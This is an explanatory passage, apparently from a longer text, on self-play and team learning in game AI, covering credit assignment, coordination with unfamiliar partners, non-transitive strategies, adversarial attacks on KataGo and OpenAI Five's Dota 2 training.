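Xu and colleagues also trained a Fictitious Cross-Play team in Google Research Football, and it beat the programs they tested it against. They didn't report a match against a team trained by ordinary self-play, and they didn't estimate exploitability because they considered the game too complex. The football experiment therefore doesn't show whether self-play would have got stuck.

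## Learning to cooperate within a team

A good team policy may exist but be hard for the players to learn. Teammates usually receive the same reward, and each has to work out from it what to do while the others are still changing their behaviour.

### Ten players, six trillion combinations

Studies of Google Research Football often leave the goalkeeper to the simulator's built-in code, because goalkeepers have different actions from other players. The remaining ten players have 19 actions each, so a single controller for all ten must choose among 19¹⁰ (about 6.1 trillion) combinations at every step. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need an hour and 42 minutes for one step of a 3,000-step match.

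Most programs avoid this by giving each player a separate policy. Each policy outputs 19 probabilities, so the team needs only 190 numbers per step. The probability of any combination of actions is the product of the players' separate probabilities.

Players with separate policies can produce any fixed combination of actions. But, as with the passer and runner, they can't produce every random mixture of combinations unless they share a signal such as a coin flip.

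One compromise is to choose the players' actions one after another, feeding each choice into the next. Ten choices among 19 options can then produce any mixture of team actions. The Multi-Agent Transformer works this way. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared it with six other methods against the simulator's built-in opponent. The transformer won 59.7% of eleven-a-side matches, more than any other method, but it needs a central computer to choose every player's actions during the match.

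### Who deserves credit for a goal

Suppose a striker can shoot or pass back, while a winger can make a run or stay put. The run draws a defender away and raises a shot's chance of scoring from 10% to 20%. A pass back leads to a goal 2% of the time, whatever the winger does. The two players choose at the same time, and each currently picks each of their two options half the time.

A goal gives every teammate the same reward, including a left-back at the other end of the pitch. The team's average chance of scoring is 8.5%, so a simple way to give credit is to subtract 8.5 from the chance that the players' choices produced. The table shows this and a second measure, both in percentage points.

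| Winger | Striker | Chance of a goal | Simple credit for everyone | Counterfactual credit for the winger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | Shoots | 20% | +11.5 | +5 |
| Runs | Passes back | 2% | −6.5 | 0 |
| Stays | Shoots | 10% | +1.5 | −5 |
| Stays | Passes back | 2% | −6.5 | 0 |

With simple credit, the winger gets blamed for a good run if the striker passes back, and gets a small reward for staying put if the striker shoots. Running averages +2.5 and staying −2.5, so these errors cancel out, but only over many attacks. In a full match, the choices of eight other teammates add more noise.

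Counterfactual credit compares what the winger did with the winger's other options, while keeping everyone else's actions the same. For player *i* in situation *s*, it is

*Q*(*s*, *a*ᵢ, *b*) − Σ π(*a*′) *Q*(*s*, *a*′, *b*)

where *a*ᵢ is the player's action, *b* is what the teammates did, and *Q* is the value of the whole combination. The sum runs over all the player's possible actions *a*′, weighted by their probabilities π(*a*′). The averages are still +2.5 and −2.5, but the individual figures vary much less. The left-back's credit is zero in every row, because nothing the left-back did affected the chance of a goal.

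Jakob Foerster and colleagues based a learning method called COMA on this idea in 2018. The program has to learn *Q*, including for combinations it has rarely tried, which is difficult. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) cites a comparison in which COMA did clearly worse than a rival method, QMIX, in StarCraft battles and some simpler games.

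Football programs have learned useful movement off the ball without counterfactual credit. In the eleven-a-side matches that Song, Jiang and colleagues studied, teammates usually distracted defenders while one player dribbled through and shot. Defenders often stepped forward together to catch attackers offside, so players with separate policies can learn an offside trap, at least against the built-in opponent. However, the training gave a bonus for moving the ball forward, and the teams passed less than the researchers wanted. The researchers also didn't test whether the distracting runs made goals more likely, so some of the runs may have been accidental.

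### Teammates who keep changing

The value of the winger's run depends on how often the striker shoots. Suppose the run gains the team ten percentage points if the striker shoots, but also leaves a gap that loses the team the equivalent of three. If the striker shoots with probability *p*, running is worth 10*p* − 3 points more than staying. The winger should stay while *p* is below 30% and run once it is higher. A winger who learned to stay when the striker rarely shot will have to unlearn this as the striker improves.

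In effect, each player is learning a game whose rules keep changing. The probability that a player's action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation *s*′ is

*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ π(*b* | *s*) *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*)

where the sum runs over everyone else's possible actions *b*, and π(*b* | *s*) is the probability that they choose them. The simulator's own rules, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*), stay fixed, but π changes whenever the other players learn. The usual convergence proofs for a single learner assume that the left-hand side is fixed too, so they don't apply here.

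Methods that repeatedly train on stored games may also be learning from games in which teammates played differently than they do now. PPO avoids much of this problem because it trains on recent games and limits the size of each update. TiZero also limits the change in the whole team's joint policy.

### Training together, playing apart

In centralised training with decentralised execution, the program learns with a view of the whole game, which no player will have in a match. Each player then acts only on their own observations.

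PPO suits this approach because it uses two networks. The policy network chooses actions, and the value network, which helps evaluate them, is used only during training. In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), the teammates' value network takes information about the whole game as input, whereas in independent PPO (IPPO) it takes only each player's own observations.

Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO and IPPO at Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.0 points out of 25 and IPPO 20.8. With two players, their averages were almost equal, at 23.9 and 24.0.

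Google Research Football is a poor test of whether the extra information given to MAPPO's central value network helps, because each player can already observe the whole pitch. Yu and colleagues therefore treat MAPPO and IPPO as the same method there. In the eleven-a-side comparison by Song, Jiang and colleagues, MAPPO won 45.4% of its matches and IPPO 52.7%, so the central value network brought no visible benefit. The network might help more if the simulator limited what players could see.

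QMIX, which Tabish Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses central information in a different way. Each player has a network that rates the player's own 19 actions. During training, a mixing network combines the ratings of the chosen actions into an estimate of the team's total value. Raising one player's rating can never lower this total:

∂*Q*_total / ∂*Q*ᵢ ≥ 0

The combination with the highest estimated value is therefore the one in which each player takes their own highest-rated action. The team can find it by comparing 190 ratings instead of six trillion combinations, and doesn't need the mixing network after training.

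This restriction causes problems when the best action depends on what teammates choose at the same moment. In an offside trap, a defender should step up if the others do and stay back if they don't. QMIX has to rate one of these actions at least as highly as the other whatever the others do, so some of its estimates will be wrong, although it may still choose a good combination of actions.

Results for QMIX vary a lot between studies. In a practice attack with three players against one defender and a goalkeeper, Yu and colleagues found that it scored 8% of the time, compared with 88% for PPO. In the comparison by Song, Jiang and colleagues, it succeeded 87% of the time in the same scenario, close to MAPPO's 90%. The two studies used different settings, so the low figure doesn't show that QMIX can't learn this attack. But in full matches, QMIX and a related method won no games at five-a-side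 or eleven-a-side, while the methods that adjust policies directly won at least 95% at five-a-side and at least 45% at eleven-a-side. Song, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the number of combinations is the cause.

Many programs also use a single network for all the players. Song and colleagues shared both the policy and the value network when they trained eleven-a-side teams from scratch. Each match then provides ten players' experience to train one set of parameters. The players can still behave differently because they have different observations, and some versions also tell the network which player it is controlling, but the players may become too alike. In tests on smaller scenarios, separate networks did slightly better in some cases, did worse in counterattacks, and took much longer to train.

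### Private codes and strangers

Teammates who train together can develop signals that nobody else understands. MacQueen and Wright, in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give an example in which two players each choose *a* or *b* and score a point if they match. One pair may learn always to choose *a* and another always to choose *b*. Both pairs score every time, but players from different pairs never match. An equilibrium policy in a cooperative game may therefore be useless with a new partner, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game it is safe against any opponent.

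*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers, in which two players score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine because they are worth more, but two separately trained players will match only about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would do much better with the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out.

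Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, makes training partners act more like strangers. Before each training game, the program randomly relabels the parts of the game that are interchangeable, such as the nine equal levers. It then looks for the policy that maximises

average over relabellings φ of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂))

where *J* is the average score and π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies. A player who always pulls the third lever now has a partner whose "third" lever could be any of the nine, so the habit earns only 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever always keeps its place. The method only works if the programmer knows which parts are interchangeable.

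Hanabi is a cooperative card game with five colours. Players try to play the cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points, and can give each other limited hints about colours or numbers. A hint can also have a private meaning. For example, one program hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

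Cross-play measures this problem by pairing players from separate training runs. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to improve cross-play without telling the program which colours are interchangeable. The method gives PPO a larger bonus for random play during training, then has the players always choose their most likely action in the test games.

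| Study | Training method | Players | Score with training partners | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Self-play | 2 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| | Self-play with other-play | 2 | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| | Other-play and an extra prediction task | 2 | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Forkel and colleagues | PPO, small randomness bonus | 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| | PPO, larger bonus | 2 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
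| | PPO, small randomness bonus | 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| | PPO, larger bonus | 5 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

Part of the improvement in the third row comes from the extra task of predicting whether a card was safe to play. This task alone raised the cross-play score to 17.65.

The larger randomness bonus works because it discourages players from committing to an arbitrary code early in training. Forkel and colleagues proved that, with a large enough bonus, an idealised version of the training always reaches the same policy, which treats interchangeable options alike.

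Too much randomness can prevent cooperation. In one small game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob gains 10 points for guessing which it is or loses 10 for guessing wrong. Alice can send a signal with no agreed meaning, give up points to show Bob the animal, or quit for 1 point. If showing it takes 3 points, the players learn to do so and earn 7. If it takes 8, showing it could still earn 2, but Alice learns to quit because Bob plays too randomly to guess reliably even after seeing the animal.

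The partners in these tests all come from the same training method, a setting called zero-shot coordination. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether small programming differences would disrupt other-play. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, players from different versions of the program averaged 4.85 points together, compared with 4.89 for players from the same version.

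Ad hoc teamwork is harder because the partner could be anyone. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tests it with human-like Hanabi partners trained on more than 147,000 recorded games. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) notes that doing well in cross-play with partners trained by the same method is necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with unfamiliar ones. In a small test by Hu and colleagues, twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play program and 9.15 with an ordinary self-play one.

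### What small card teams have learned

If teammates can stay together, self-play can teach them to cooperate extremely well. Sokota and colleagues also used the methods behind their Stratego program, Ataraxos, to train agents to play Hanabi. The table gives the results of 10,000 games for each number of players, in which every player searched before moving.

| Players | Average score | Perfect games |
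|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.65 | 77.5% |
| 3 | 24.86 | 89.9% |
| 4 | 24.85 | 88.4% |
| 5 | 24.41 | 58.1% |

These scores are close to the maximum of 25, which some deals make impossible to reach. The average rose as more players used search, so searching separately didn't stop them from cooperating.

Dou dizhu is more like football because it has opponents as well as teammates. Two "peasants" with separate hidden hands play against a "landlord", and each player tries to get rid of all their cards. If either peasant finishes first, both peasants win. Ataraxos beat PerfectDou, the previous best program, by an average of 0.199 points a deal, and an older program, DouZero, by 0.350. The programs played each deal twice, swapping sides, to make the comparison fair.

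The results in Hanabi and dou dizhu are good evidence that self-play can learn teamwork when teammates have different information. However, teams had at most five players in Hanabi and two in dou dizhu. Players also took turns, so each saw the previous move before responding. In football, ten outfield teammates act at once, which creates a huge number of combinations of actions that don't arise in these card games.

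### Does a football team need to play with strangers?

Players on a simulated football team can train and play together, so poor cross-play scores needn't matter. Private codes may even help, since opponents will find them harder to read. The team only has to avoid mixing players who learned different codes in separate training runs. Fictitious Cross-Play does this by choosing one saved policy for the whole team before each match.

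A robot that joins a human team would have to work with strangers and understand more than their literal instructions. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated the chance that each card played in Hanabi was a mistake, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. Human pairs made mistakes 26.2 percentage points less often than these calculations predicted, and people with AI partners 16.4 points less often. The human pairs came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, so casual players probably rely less on conventions. Such a gap can also arise without an agreed code, if a partner tends to point out useful cards.

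Training on human play can help programs cooperate. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports that programs trained to stay close to human play outscored human experts when each played Hanabi with unfamiliar partners. The experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours, did better than the programs when their partners were also experts, although each group included few games.

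People can also agree on a few conventions before they start, such as who goes in goal in a casual football match. Chirra and colleagues gave language models a written description of conventions that human Hanabi players use and had them write programs to follow it. These programs cooperated better than earlier methods with a bot that used the same conventions. A football robot could receive similar instructions about positions or set pieces, but it would also have to interpret its teammates' movements in a fraction of a second, which Hanabi doesn't require.

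## Strategies that beat one another in a circle

A team whose players cooperate well can still do badly against one style of play. Suppose a side that presses high up the pitch usually beats one that passes slowly out from the back, the slow passers usually beat a long-ball side, and the long-ball side usually beats the pressing side by kicking over it. Then none of the three is best, and how good each looks depends on its opponent.

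This is called non-transitivity. Zhang and colleagues define a two-player zero-sum game as non-transitive if it has policies *A*, *B* and *C* for which *u*(*A*, *B*) > 0 and *u*(*B*, *C*) > 0 but *u*(*A*, *C*) ≤ 0, where *u*(*A*, *B*) is *A*'s average result against *B*. The definition uses averages, so a circle of lucky single results, like some of those in the World Cup data, doesn't count.

In the penalty kick, strategies circled around a mixed equilibrium for a single decision. Non-transitivity is instead a relation between whole policies, and it can occur even if no decision requires randomising. In Go, a perfect player would never lose a two-game match in which the players swap colours. Imperfect players can still beat one another in a circle because they have different weaknesses.

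### Why beating the latest version may not be progress

Self-play works best if every policy has a single rating *f*, and the result of *v* against *w* depends only on *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*). A new version that beats the last one then has a higher rating, so it also does better against every other policy. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play relies on this assumption. They also give a simple example, the disc game, in which self-play fails completely.

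In the disc game, each policy is a point (*v*₁, *v*₂) inside a circle, here with radius 1. Its result against another policy (*w*₁, *w*₂) is *v*₁*w*₂ − *v*₂*w*₁. The best response to a policy on the edge of the circle is the point a quarter-turn clockwise from it. Starting from (1, 0), self-play with best responses goes like this:

| Version | Position | Result against the previous version | Result against the first version |
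|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | – | 0 |
| 2 | (0, −1) | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |

Every version beats the previous one by the largest possible margin, but the fifth is identical to the first. Someone who compared each version only with the previous one would see constant improvement.

Few games are this extreme. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a part that ratings explain and a purely cyclic part. The size of the cyclic part is what matters for football.

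### Two football programs and a built-in opponent

Kurach and colleagues ran a small experiment on this in Google Research Football. They trained program A against the simulator's built-in opponent at medium difficulty, then froze A and trained program B against it. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the published standard deviations.

| Match | Average goal difference | Standard deviation over 5 repetitions | 95% interval for the average |
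|---|---|---|---|
| A against the built-in program | +4.25 | 1.72 | 2.1 to 6.4 |
| B against A | +11.93 | 2.19 | 9.2 to 14.6 |
| B against the built-in program | −0.27 | 0.33 | −0.7 to 0.1 |

The five repetitions show that A beat the built-in program and that B beat A, but not that B was worse than the built-in program, since the interval for that match includes zero. If ratings alone determined the results, though, B should have beaten the built-in program by about 16 goals, and the five repetitions easily rule that out.

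One can split these results, as Balduzzi and colleagues do, into a part explained by ratings and a cyclic part, weighting the three programs equally. The best-fitting ratings are +3.89 for B, −1.33 for the built-in program and −2.56 for A. They place A below the built-in program, even though A beat it by four goals. Each of the three results differs from the gap between the two programs' ratings by 5.48 goals, so the cyclic part is large.

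However, B trained only against A, so this wasn't self-play. B could win by exploiting A's mistakes, and its training didn't reward it for handling anything A didn't do. In self-play the opponent changes along with the learner, and a weakness that one version exploits may disappear in the next. The experiment shows that football policies can be strongly non-transitive, but it doesn't show that self-play would keep cycling through the same strategies.

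### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that most games people enjoy have a structure shaped like a spinning top. Height represents a strategy's general strength, and the width at each height shows how much the strategies there beat one another in circles. The shape is widest in the middle. It narrows towards the top, because style matters less among the best players, and towards the bottom, where strategies lose to nearly all others.

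Very long circles provably exist. Two players can use their early moves as a code to tell each other which strategy they are following, and one of them can then lose on purpose. This makes any pattern of wins and losses possible. Tic-tac-toe allows any such pattern among 47 strategies, and Go has a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. But players who are trying to win don't behave like this, so we can learn little from the proof about how they play.

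Czarnecki and colleagues therefore also took samples from nine two-player games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and Go on a 3-by-3 board. For most of the games, they created about 1,000 programs by varying the search depth and random seed, and included some that tried to lose. For StarCraft II, they used policies from the training of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program.

They then sorted each game's programs into clusters. To get the first cluster, they treated choosing a program as a game in itself, found a Nash equilibrium, and took the programs it uses. They removed those programs, found an equilibrium among the rest to get the second cluster, and so on. A cluster's place in this order measures strength, and its size measures non-transitivity.

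The clusters were largest at medium strength, as the picture predicts. This wasn't true of Blotto, a game from game theory in which two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. Its clusters kept growing as strength increased, because stronger play required mixing more and more plans.

The evidence covers only a small fraction of possible strategies. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷, and most of the sampled programs were variants of two search methods. None of the nine games was football or any other team game.

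### How many opponents a program needs

The picture also predicts how many opponents a program should train against. Suppose a game has four layers of strategies, containing 1, 3, 20 and 5 from strongest to weakest. Every strategy beats all those in lower layers, and strategies within a layer can beat one another in circles. The program keeps a fixed number of opponents and repeatedly replaces one of them with a new strategy that beats them all.

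If the three strategies in the second layer beat one another like rock, paper and scissors, a program that keeps only one opponent can circle among them forever. If it keeps all three, it has to move up to the top strategy, the only one that beats them all. A program that starts at the bottom needs up to 20 opponents to be sure of getting through the third layer, while one that starts in the second layer needs only three.

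Czarnecki and colleagues tested a similar rule on their samples, starting with the weakest programs. Small populations got stuck in circles, but above a critical size, training reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. No population size was enough in the disc game, but training needed only one opponent in a game where ratings fully explained the results.

If this is right, search may have helped AlphaZero avoid the widest part of the top by making it fairly strong early on. A football program that starts from random play without search would have to pass through that wide middle, where it needs many different opponents. But nobody knows the size of a real game's layers in advance.

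### Training against more than the latest self

The simplest remedy is to save past versions and draw opponents from them. In fictitious self-play, every past version is equally likely to be chosen. This helps prevent forgetting, but after 1,000 versions half the games are against the oldest 500, most of which may be too weak to learn from. Zhang and colleagues describe a compromise that draws only from recent versions, such as the latest half.

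Policy-space response oracles choose the mixture of opponents more carefully. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. Start with one policy for each side, such as one that acts at random.
2. Play the saved policies against one another and record the average results in a table.
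3. Treat the table as a small game in which each side chooses a saved policy, and work out how often each side should choose each one, for example by finding a Nash equilibrium.
4. Train a new policy for each side against frozen opponents drawn from this mixture.
5. Save the new policies and return to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the only saved policy is Rock. The best response is Paper, so Paper is added. The equilibrium between Rock and Paper is to always play Paper, so the next policy added is Scissors. With all three saved, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat that mix on average. At this point, simple self-play would train only against Scissors and go back to Rock.

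If the best responses and equilibria are computed exactly, this process always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game, though it may have to save every possible strategy first. In practice, step 4 uses reinforcement learning and finds only an approximate best response. For a football team, this step can also fail if teammates learn separately and miss a change of tactics that they would have to make together.

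Filling in the table can also take a lot of computing time. A hundred football policies make 4,950 pairings. At 120 matches per pairing, the number needed to detect an edge of 0.3 goals in the earlier example, they require 594,000 matches, or nearly two weeks on the six-core machine. To keep the table small, the program should treat each team as one player. With ten policies per team, the table has 100 entries, but with ten policies for each of the 22 players it would have 10²².

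*Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation needed for training by using one network for the whole population. An extra input selects which policy the network plays, so all the policies can share basic skills such as moving. Changing one policy could accidentally change the others, so the method trains the network to preserve the old policies' behaviour while it adds a new one. Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation the method needs, as in *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026).

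League training, which DeepMind developed for AlphaStar, assigns policies different roles. The main agents, which are meant to become strong, train against one another and against saved policies. Main exploiters are trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters to find weaknesses that the whole league shares. The league saves copies of the exploiters, so the main agents have to learn to beat them. Fictitious Cross-Play's counter policies serve a similar purpose for teams.

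AlphaStar's league also chose difficult opponents more often. If *p* is the learner's win rate against an opponent, one possible weight for that opponent is (1 − *p*)². Each opponent's share of games is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An alternative weight, *p*(1 − *p*), favours opponents similar in strength to the learner.

| Win rate *p* | (1 − *p*)² | Share of games | *p*(1 − *p*) | Share of games |
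|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 27.8% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71.1% | 0.16 | 32% |

The first rule concentrates training on the learner's weaknesses, but it can waste time on opponents that the learner can't yet beat. The second gives such opponents little weight. Both give zero weight to an opponent that the learner always beats, so the learner could lose the ability to beat that opponent without the program detecting it.

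Noisy results make the weights unreliable. If two teams are equal, one might easily win three or seven of ten decisive matches by luck. Under the first rule, the weight would be 0.49 after three wins and 0.09 after seven. A football league would therefore need many matches to estimate each win rate.

All these methods also share a limitation, which is that they only protect against styles of play that turn up during training.

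### Beating KataGo

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in perfect-information zero-sum games, which include Go, chess and shogi, but can cycle in games such as poker. This guarantee does not cover self-play with neural networks like AlphaZero's.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, just as B trained against a frozen A. The attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones that searched more.

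The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, but this mainly worked when KataGo played without search, and a simple rule stopped it. The second attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo's search made 4,096 visits to positions per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo made 10 million visits per move. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

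The attacker was bad at Go in general. Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo bot online without computer help.

Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim that Go becomes more transitive as skill increases. It contradicts the simple model in which every strategy beats all those in lower layers, but not the clusters, because a stronger cluster only has to do at least as well overall as a weaker one. It also weakens the practical advice, since a program can be far above human level and still need to train against strange, weak opponents.

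### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. Later versions learned to beat the original attacker. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against a May 2023 version that used 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the kind of network KataGo uses. They then trained attackers against each defended program. The 27% result in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

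| Defended program | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| | Same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
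| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. The defences increased the computation needed for attacks, and more search usually helped KataGo. But versions of KataGo trained against attacks coped much better with those attacks than with new ones, even when the new attack was another version of the ring.

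Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. If a program trains only against opponents that play the way it does, training may never correct how it misjudges rings. They suggest policy-space response oracles as a possible remedy but didn't test them.

More recent evidence is less systematic. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists these attacks among the imperfections of programs like KataGo. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the former world number one Ke Jie said on a livestream in August 2026 that people could beat the best Go programs with deliberately silly play, even after giving them nine stones. His remark was not a test, but Wang and colleagues' Go expert had already beaten a KataGo bot after giving it the same handicap.

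Ordinary play is still much harder. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game series (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*), but the conditions helped Shin. In the second game, Shin started with a two-stone advantage worth about 17 points and won by 4½ (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). Shin had five hours for the game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move.

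### How different football is

The attacks on KataGo make the A and B experiment a weak reason to treat football differently from Go. In both games, a program that trained against one frozen opponent learned to beat it heavily without becoming good at the game in general. Self-play still made Go programs superhuman against people who play normally, so non-transitivity alone needn't prevent it from doing the same in football.

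In theory, Go and football still differ at the highest level. Go has a fixed policy that nobody can beat over a pair of games with the colours swapped, so a program could escape any circle by learning that policy. In football everyone acts at once, and even an excellent team may be beatable if its tactics are completely predictable, so it may have to vary them, as in Blotto. A single policy can do this by choosing partly at random, but it first has to learn several good styles, each of which takes many matches. Nobody knows how many styles a top football program would need.

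## Self-play in Dota 2, StarCraft II and other complex video games

Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a large map, is a harder test for self-play than a card game such as dou dizhu. Like football, it has bigger teams, players who all act at once and thousands of decisions per game. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a program trained by self-play, beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions.

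### How OpenAI Five learned

Each Dota 2 player controls one character, called a hero. Heroes collect gold, buy items and destroy towers on the way to the opponents' base, and a team wins by destroying the main building there. A team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. The game also involves luck, since attacks do varying amounts of damage and some abilities work only part of the time.

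*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained its Dota 2 program. The program acts 7.5 times a second, so a 45-minute game takes about 20,000 steps, nearly seven times as many as a full match in Google Research Football. Five copies of one network control the five heroes. At every step, each copy receives about 16,000 numbers describing the visible part of the game, and it has a memory of what it saw earlier.

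Teammates in Dota 2 share what they see, so the five copies have nearly the same information. But each copy chooses its hero's action without access to the others' next actions. The same is largely true of a team in Google Research Football.

The program learned with PPO and used no search during play. The latest version played itself in 80% of its training games and an earlier version in the other 20%. Each saved version *i* had a score *q*ᵢ, and the program picked it as an opponent with a probability *p*ᵢ proportional to e^(*q*ᵢ). Whenever the latest version beat it, its score fell by

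0.01 / (*N* *p*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of saved versions. Without the *p*ᵢ, the scores of frequently chosen opponents would fall faster just because they played more. Dividing by it means that, on average, a score falls at a rate that depends only on how often the latest version wins. Opponents that the program has outgrown gradually drop out, while awkward ones remain.

OpenAI used human games for only one purpose, which was to vary the items that heroes bought during training.

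### Rewards and team spirit

Each hero earned 5 points for winning, and OpenAI added rewards for things players generally consider useful. For example, a hero gained 0.006 points for each unit of gold and lost 1 point for dying. Destroying one of the opponents' barracks gave every teammate 6 points.

Heroes become much stronger during a game, so the later stages produce more of these rewards, and training would tend to neglect the early stages. The program therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6^(*T*/10), where *T* is the number of minutes played. After 40 minutes, a barracks was worth only about 0.8 points. The program also subtracted the opponents' average reward from each hero's, which kept the game zero-sum. The zone bonus in Google Research Football has no such subtraction.

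OpenAI dealt with the problem of sharing credit among teammates through a setting called team spirit, τ. If hero *i* earns ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero's final reward is

*r*ᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing. With τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.76 points and each teammate receives 0.06. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. A low team spirit makes learning less noisy, because a hero's reward depends mostly on its own actions, but it gives the hero little reason to help anyone else. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. In smaller tests, τ = 0 worked best at the very start, but higher values soon performed better.

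The extra rewards made learning much faster, but the program could learn to play without them. On OpenAI's rating scale, a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. Random play scores 0 and a simple hand-written program about 105. In a small test that rewarded only the final result, self-play reached 155. The version that beat the world champions scored 254, and it's unclear how strong the program could have become if only the final result had been rewarded.

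The program also coped with long delays between actions and rewards. When Berner and colleagues raised the discount factor of a skilled version, which gave more weight to later rewards, it kept improving up to the longest horizons they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes. Those horizons are 2,700 to 5,400 steps long, compared with 3,000 steps for a whole match in Google Research Football.

### From losing to professionals to beating the champions

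In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, Dota 2's world championship. The Wire reported that its heroes tended to stay together even when they should have spread out. At one stage of development, Berner and colleagues had noticed a similar habit of moving as a group of five, which brought quick rewards but gave up resources elsewhere on the map.

The heroes' habit of staying in a group could be a local equilibrium of the kind Xu and colleagues studied, because a hero who leaves the group alone may get killed. Nobody has tested this. OpenAI tried penalising heroes who left randomly assigned areas, but a later experiment suggested the penalty hadn't helped much. The final version moved its heroes around the map more than human teams do, so self-play seems to have ended the habit.

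On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to nil. It had also won all ten of its listed games against three other professional teams since October 2018. The two wins over OG are weak evidence on their own, because a team equal to OG would win both games a quarter of the time, but a team equal to its opponents would win all twelve games only about once in 4,096 attempts.

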